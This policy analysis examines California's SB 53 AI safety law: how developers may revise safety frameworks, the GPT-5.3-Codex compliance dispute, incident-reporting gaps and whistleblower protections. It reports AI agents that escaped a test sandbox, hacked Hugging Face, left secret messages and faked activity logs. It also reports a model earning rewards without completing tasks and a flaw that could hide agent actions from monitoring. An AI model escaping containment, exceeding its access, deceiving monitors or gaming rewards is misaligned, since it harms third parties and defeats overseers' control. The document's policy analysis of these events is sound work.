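A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't define "material" or specify what the justification must contain.

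Nobody has the power to reject the justification. A company could write that it dropped a safeguard because the safeguard was expensive and its rivals didn't use it. That might embarrass the company, but it would be a justification, and if it were true the attorney general could not call it misleading. The state would have a case if the company gave a false reason, such as citing nonexistent research that showed the safeguard was useless. The company must also keep describing its approach to all ten required subjects, so it could raise a danger threshold but couldn't stop addressing thresholds.

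A developer can also weaken its framework just before a release. Suppose a company's framework requires outside testing before it releases a model. The company finishes a model on 1 June, deletes the requirement on 2 June, and launches on 3 June with no outside tests. If it publishes the new framework and its reasons on 2 June, it appears to have complied with SB 53, which sets no waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect.

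The case is less clear if the company launches on 3 June and publishes the change on 2 July, the last day allowed. The attorney general could argue that the law binds a company to its published framework, so the old promise still applied at launch. The company could answer that allowing 30 days to publish a change would be pointless if the change took effect only on publication. No court appears to have ruled on this. A careful company would avoid the argument by publishing the change before launch, particularly because it must release a transparency report at launch describing the steps it took to follow its framework. If the company claimed compliance in that report while the public could read only the old framework, the report might be misleading.

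A developer can make its own safeguards harder to weaken later. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company will update the document, so a company could promise a month's notice before weakening any safeguard, and the law would then hold it to that promise. But the company could still remove the notice period after giving notice of that change.

### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

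OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The framework rates models in areas such as cybersecurity and has two danger levels, High and Critical. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated High until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". For a Critical model, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

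The revision loosened the conditions on release by tying them partly to what competitors do. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI itself would judge whether overall risk had increased, and it could argue that a second dangerous model adds little once the first is on the market. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to relax its requirements when competition is strongest. Because the exception is already in the text, OpenAI could probably use it without modifying the framework and having to justify the change. The revision also added published reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which give outsiders more information but do not restrict the company further.

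Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had warned about this kind of retreat under competition when it endorsed SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months when the policy changed. California could have enforced the old pledge only if Anthropic's separate compliance framework repeated it, and even then Anthropic could have removed it by publishing its reasons.

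Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or revised frameworks in 2025, also before SB 53 took effect. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, which leaves it room to forgo them, much as OpenAI's framework does. Its September version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research.

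Meta's first framework, in February 2025, said the company would stop developing a model with critical risks that it could not reduce, and would not release one with high risks. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had an equally dangerous model, the condition on development could therefore lapse without any change to the framework's text. xAI's draft from the same month covered only future models. Its August version tightened the conditions on release by adding numerical limits, including an undemanding one that a model must lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure.

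OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside experts argued that the models involved had reached the Critical level. According to Nolan's July article, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards good enough for a Critical model. Taken literally, this promise allowed the company to resume after writing the standards but before meeting them, although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that reduce the risk during development.

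The experts disagreed about how clear the threshold was. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met it on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the framework mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI might argue that its models had not exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack, and preliminary evidence that a separate model called Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had already paused some of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects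 Astra's risk level to the framework's commitment to pause, which makes the pause the best example so far of a developer acting in line with a written promise. It does not show that SB 53 caused the pause, since OpenAI had just suffered a serious security failure and had other reasons to stop.

OpenAI's new rules require closer monitoring of advanced models that can use external tools, with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the most capable training runs. If OpenAI applied that to all its training and kept the same computing budget, about a sixth of the budget would go to monitoring. A company that triples its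 computing every year would make up the difference in about two months. This self-imposed delay would be much longer than the few days that the paperwork might take.

In November OpenAI published further safeguards for research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training environments with no internet connection and an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. These details are specific enough for a court to test, and California could enforce them directly if OpenAI included them in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

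### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. But according to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card published with the model, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was treating it as High in case it did.

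A High rating triggers several kinds of protection. Some are meant to stop customers from misusing the model. OpenAI listed its measures against misuse at the launch, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features (Fortune, 2026). Other protections are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these other protections. If the framework required them, OpenAI had broken its own promise and therefore SB 53. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

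OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained its meaning in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

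Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI called the criteria unclear to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project also challenged OpenAI's evidence about autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, while an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

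The two sides therefore disagreed about what the framework required and who had to prove what. OpenAI had no proof that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity but assumed that it might be. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have added the safeguards. But the framework may not have required this, and a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised, not what would have been prudent.

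The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a case under SB 53 over this model. OpenAI later released more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so the accusation had no visible effect on its pace.

The argument returned in July over the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They had reportedly worked independently for days, and one of the models behind them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also rated High for cybersecurity. These models seemed to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition for the extra safeguards. Johnston asked where the safeguards were, and OpenAI said it was carrying out a thorough review. In a lawsuit filed in November, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".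 The suit relies on older laws, so a developer may face legal trouble for breaking its own safety policy even without SB 53.

### Whether publicity or liability shapes the promises

Supporters of this approach can argue that having to justify changes publicly discourages companies from weakening their safety frameworks, because employees, customers and journalists can compare a company's reason with its earlier statements. Weakening a promise shortly before a launch would look especially bad, because readers would suspect that the new model had failed the old test.

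But how much a company's reputation suffers from explaining a change to its framework depends on how embarrassing the reason is. Anthropic dropped its best-known pledge in public, and OpenAI put its clause about rivals in its published framework. Many customers and investors will accept a competitor's progress as a reason. The harm is also smaller if other leading developers have already made the same change, because no single company then looks unusually careless.

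The opposite worry is that legal liability rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of a named set of hacking tests, while another promises that risks will be "appropriately managed". The state could use a single test result to prove that the first company broke its promise, but the second company could defend almost any release. Lawyers at the second company would probably advise against the first company's wording, even if the engineers there preferred it.

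The Codex dispute partly supports this worry, because OpenAI's defence depended on ambiguous wording. But OpenAI wrote that wording in April 2025, before SB 53's duty to comply existed, so liability cannot have caused the ambiguity. OpenAI's recent changes are also evidence against the worry, since it published a 35-second limit when it could have written only that it would stop its models promptly. Perhaps public pressure after the attack mattered more to the company than a possible fine.

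The EU also limits how vague most leading developers can be in their frameworks. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter must give the AI Office measurable risk tiers, and writing one precise framework for both places may be easier than keeping a separate, vague one for California. Meta has not signed, so it has more freedom in how it words its framework.

Developers' freedom to revise their frameworks seems to matter more for the pace of development than vague wording does. Even a precise promise won't delay a launch for long if the company can delete it the day before. Legislators could change that by keeping an old promise in force for, say, 90 days after a company publishes a weaker one. A developer whose finished model breached the old promise would then have to add the promised safeguards or wait until the 90 days had passed.

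## Incident reporting and the development pauses of 2026

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, and California officials concluded that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not fit any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused parts of their training after the incident. Those pauses are the strongest evidence that anything slowed frontier development in 2026, but neither company mentioned a transparency law in its account of its summer pauses.

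### What developers must report

The California Legislature's text counts any of these as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
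4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour don't count.

The injury requirement leaves out some serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone died or was hurt as a result. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that includes a theft of weights that damages property, but that definition doesn't affect what companies must report.

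Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can file reports too, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them.

The reports are confidential. SB 53 exempts them from the public records law, and officials who forward one to the legislature or another agency must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The anonymized yearly summary, which starts in 2027, goes to the legislature and the governor. It might show how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which companies had them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's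 data breach law, which requires hacked companies to tell the public. Customers and investors therefore can't respond to an incident report under SB 53 unless the company or an official chooses to reveal it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

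Nobody died or was injured, so SB 53's categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The harm was also far below a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Data can count as property under the law, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

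That leaves deception, which has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined all three in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each uncertain.

The first condition is that the models deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought there was a case for this, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might have just used every means available, and at the time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofit METR published an investigation which found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a clear form of deception because it misleads anyone monitoring the system.

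The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, as METR notes in a guide to AI regulations. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so this condition is probably met. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, writing that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an incident with little financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than mass death or a billion dollars in damage. The state could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. Both happened here on a small scale. The statute contains no test for whether a small incident demonstrates a materially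 higher risk of a huge one, which leaves the question to judgement.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the attack fell short of the reporting threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, stated this position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR had published its findings about the faked logs. News coverage mostly followed the state's reading or looked only at the categories that require harm. KQED, for example, described the law as covering incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and left out deception.

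The case for reporting was therefore stronger by September than when officials first considered it. The 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI might have owed a report once it learned about the logs. Outsiders can't tell whether it filed one, because the report would be confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

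The state would have learned little from a report at first. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 21 July, it would have had until 5 August to file a short statement about an attack it had already announced. OpenAI later gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, far more information than the form requires, but it also set the limits of their work. According to Mission Local, the investigators looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

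Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack because it had more triggers for reporting.

### The same attack under other laws

New York's RAISE Act could not have applied because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. If it had been in force, it would probably have raised the same dispute, since Arnold and Llerena say that New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The main difference would have been New York's 72-hour deadline. If OpenAI had reached its conclusion on 21 July, a report would have been due on 24 July, three days after the public announcement.

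The EU's Code of Practice covers more. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, as the law firm BCLP explains, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face appears to fit that description. However, the AI Act's exclusion for research before a model reaches the market might apply. It should matter less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, than for the unreleased model. OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before the public knew. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for staying silent in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

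### Other incidents in 2026

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company running the tests mistakenly left internet access open. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that allowed internet access. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 had not covered the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either.

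By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If California keeps to its August reading of the law, its first yearly summary could list few incidents or none for the same period. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to widen the law.

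### What the companies stopped

The dates and reasons in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and, for September, OpenAI's statement as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Developer | When | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
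|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some research under new controls | Securing research environments and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | Setting higher safety and security standards for the run |
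| OpenAI | From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that did | Signs that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests of them | Training in lower-risk environments | Adding real-time monitoring and securing test environments |
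| OpenAI | 11 days, ending 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Tests in which agents tried to break out | A research model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's first response to the July attack was broader than the two-week pause. OpenAI says in its 18 August post that it immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any task that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed these tasks one by one and let some resume under tighter controls. The company says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

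OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, a total of 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The largest run may have been delayed longer. If OpenAI was ready to begin or continue it on 21 July, the delay until 28 August was 38 days. These delays are much longer than the few days that compliance paperwork might take, but the lost progress was probably smaller than they suggest. OpenAI describes stopping reinforcement learning and some uses of its models, but doesn't mention stopping the initial training that comes before reinforcement learning. Researchers could also analyse earlier results or prepare later runs while they waited.

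Astra is a separate case because it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Many Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

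Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for the pause and describes about 150 product engineers moving to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic wrote in its own post that those moves happened in April, months before the incidents, and that some researchers also temporarily left their training work to improve safeguards.

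The same post describes two earlier slowdowns. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to earn rewards without properly completing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic did not describe these decisions until 31 August, so other developers may well have slowed their work without telling anyone. SB 53 does not require companies to announce pauses in training.

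Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ slightly. OpenAI attributes the pause to a research model that got online through a configuration error. Counting back 11 days from 1 October would put its start at 20 September. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* places it in late September, amid growing reports of agents getting out of control. Shortly before the pause, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites.

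OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, after its own agents had found ways out of the research environment and the company had closed these escape routes. It did not announce the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

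### Why they stopped

None of the incident-reporting rules required the companies to pause, and SB 53 did not require them to announce the pauses. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

If SB 53 affected any of the pauses, it was most likely the Astra pause, because the law requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, and OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework as the reason for stronger safeguards. If its legally required framework contains the same commitment, continuing the work could have broken the law. But OpenAI slowed the work on 7 August, when it had only preliminary evidence, and did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, so it acted before the commitment clearly applied. A company worried about liability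 might also act early, but a maximum fine of $1 million per violation seems a weak reason to accept expensive delays to its most important model.

Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a binding promise. In February, six months before it stopped some of its training, the company dropped its pledge to pause development. The company said it stopped because its engineers needed time to build monitoring that could block a dangerous action as it happened.

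Information from outside did change what the companies did. Hugging Face detected the attack and published what it knew. OpenAI then announced its own role, and Anthropic says this announcement prompted it to investigate its past tests, where it found the three incidents that preceded its pause. This is close to what supporters of the indirect-brake view expect from disclosure, except that all three companies published voluntarily. The episode suggests that a law could slow development by making companies disclose such incidents, but SB 53 mostly doesn't do this because its definitions are narrow and its reports are confidential.

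A wider reporting duty might have mattered in May, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the company "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. If OpenAI had been required to report them, officials could have asked questions two months before the attack, though they still could not have ordered a pause under SB 53.

Published safety assessments would have been less useful, at least in Anthropic's case. In a later review of its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A transparency report summarises the tests a developer has run, so it could not have revealed a problem those tests missed.

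The companies' public explanations may also be incomplete. Lawyers could have raised SB 53 in the meetings where executives decided to stop training, and neither company would have needed to mention it afterwards. Internal messages or testimony could settle whether this happened.

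## Whistleblower protections

Staff may know that their company has skipped a promised test or hidden an incident long before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they tell the authorities, but their reports don't give any American official the power to stop a model. A warning can slow a project only if the company's leaders act on it or officials find grounds to act under another law.

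### Who can report, and what

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish these employees for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules. It also may not use a contract to prevent such disclosures. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe the claim, even if it turns out to be wrong.

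Employees may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's whistleblower chapter does not expressly protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

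It is also unclear who is covered. The chapter counts a theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include anyone working on information security, while a narrow one would include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Both readings exclude contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

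Employees outside this group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a supervisor. This includes reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. But section 1102.5 doesn't cover dangers that break no law. Suppose a biologist who tests a model and an engineer who maintains its servers both report that the model could help someone make a weapon, but the company's framework allows its release. SB 53 would probably protect the biologist but not the engineer.

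Even the risk the biologist reports has to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the harm must all come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. Nor would a cyberattack of any scale that a person directed the model to carry out.

### The internal channel and retaliation claims

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

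Anonymity may be hard to maintain if only a few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must have reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

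An employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons anyway. This helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence about why it punished someone.

The fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, which a company earning $70 billion a year takes in in less than five seconds. A private lawsuit could cost the company more, though lawyers and researchers differ on what an employee could win. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects employees to be able to claim damages, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws.

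### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts protected far more people. A California Legislature analysis of one version describes protections for employees and contractors who reported risks or violations. The San Francisco Public Press found that drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The governor's working group had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

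Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections against companies, and that Encode took the laboratories' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, replied that an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She overstates the requirement somewhat, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof.

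Covered employees aren't limited to reporting past harm, though some critics also misread the law on this point. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes and violations of the law, employees are protected only after someone has died or been injured. That condition comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which is used to determine whose job is covered. When the outlet asked Wiener whether employees could report a concern before harm occurred, he said he thought the protection applied "before or after", which fits the text as long as the feared harm is catastrophic.

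### Protections elsewhere

Although legislators dropped employee protections from the RAISE Act, New York's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or threaten 50 people. An AI engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, even though only California wrote new whistleblower rules for AI companies. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered substantial and specific dangers since 2025.

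The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, along with relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger. The AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect them when they report violations of federal law, weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond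 properly to a specific danger. It would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to arbitrate retaliation disputes.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). It was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, a wider House package, also contained whistleblower protections. Its sponsors have since split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared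 Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### From a report to a slower project

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. Suppose the employee worked on security and realised that the test environment might not contain the company's hacking agents. SB 53 would protect a warning about this danger only if the employee reasonably believed it could lead to a catastrophe. If the company was also breaking a promise in its framework, the employee could report the breach without having to predict how much harm it would cause.

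The attorney general could then investigate, subpoena the company and sue for a penalty under SB 53, but the test would continue in the meantime. If the investigation found a danger but no violation, the state would have even less power to act. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

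The attorney general may forward the report to other officials, but the report is as confidential as a company's own incident report, so customers and investors may never learn of it. Getting a court order under an older law, as California is trying to do against OpenAI, would require a separate case and could take months.

SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for an injunction to enforce its rules on retaliation, employee notices and reporting channels. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. For example, if a company fired a researcher for reporting a danger, a judge could order it to give her job back while the case continued, but the company could keep training the model during that time.

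Reporting inside the company can have more effect, because the quarterly updates go to officers and directors who have the authority to postpone a release or stop a training run. But if an employee filed a report the day after one update, the directors might not see it for almost three months, and the model could be on sale by then. They could also read the report and decide to go ahead.

In Europe, a report could reach the AI Office, which has stronger powers than the American states. But SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among the authorities covered employees may report to. An engineer in San Francisco who warned the AI Office might therefore lack protection under SB 53, and European employment rules would probably not prevent a Californian employer from firing her.

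### What changed when staff spoke out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February over its pursuit of human-level AI, later told a Senate hearing that departing staff also had to keep the agreement secret. After press coverage in May, OpenAI backed down and changed its contracts, but the dispute had no visible effect on its training. On 28 May, less than two weeks after the story broke, the company announced that it had begun training its next frontier model.

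SB 53 would address only part of this problem today. It bars a company from using a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. But it doesn't mention taking back equity, and it might still allow an agreement that barred only public criticism.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risks from conduct that was still legal. They asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts, and for freedom to go public if those failed. SB 53 later gave some employees an anonymous channel and protected their reports to officials, but it didn't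 give them a right to go public.

The letter's signatories did not ask any company to delay a model, so the lack of a visible delay is weak evidence that employees can't cause one. Later that June, OpenAI did postpone the first trial of ChatGPT's new voice feature by about a month, partly to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content. OpenAI did not attribute the delay to the letter, and a late voice feature would have had little effect on the pace of frontier development.

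Resignations may even make a delay less likely, because they remove people who would have argued for one. Jan Leike, who co-led Saunders's former safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had fallen behind "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and that September it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.

A more recent case shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. If SB 53 had protected her complaint, the timing might have helped her show that the complaint contributed to the firing. OpenAI would then have needed strong evidence of its own reason. But concerns about an adult product don't normally involve a catastrophic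 risk, so she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a suspected violation of the law.

None of these cases visibly delayed the training or release of a frontier model. The 2026 training pauses did, but they followed an attack that Hugging Face detected, and no employee is publicly known to have prompted the pauses.

### Protection as a deterrent

Public cases may be a poor measure of the effects of whistleblower protection. Managers who know that an engineer can safely report a skipped test may decide to run it. If the test took another week, the law would have delayed the release without producing a complaint, an investigation or a news story.

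Whistleblower protections can also encourage companies to report incidents themselves. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies that report a dangerous incident have a reason to tell their staff, because employees who don't know about the report may go to the attorney general.

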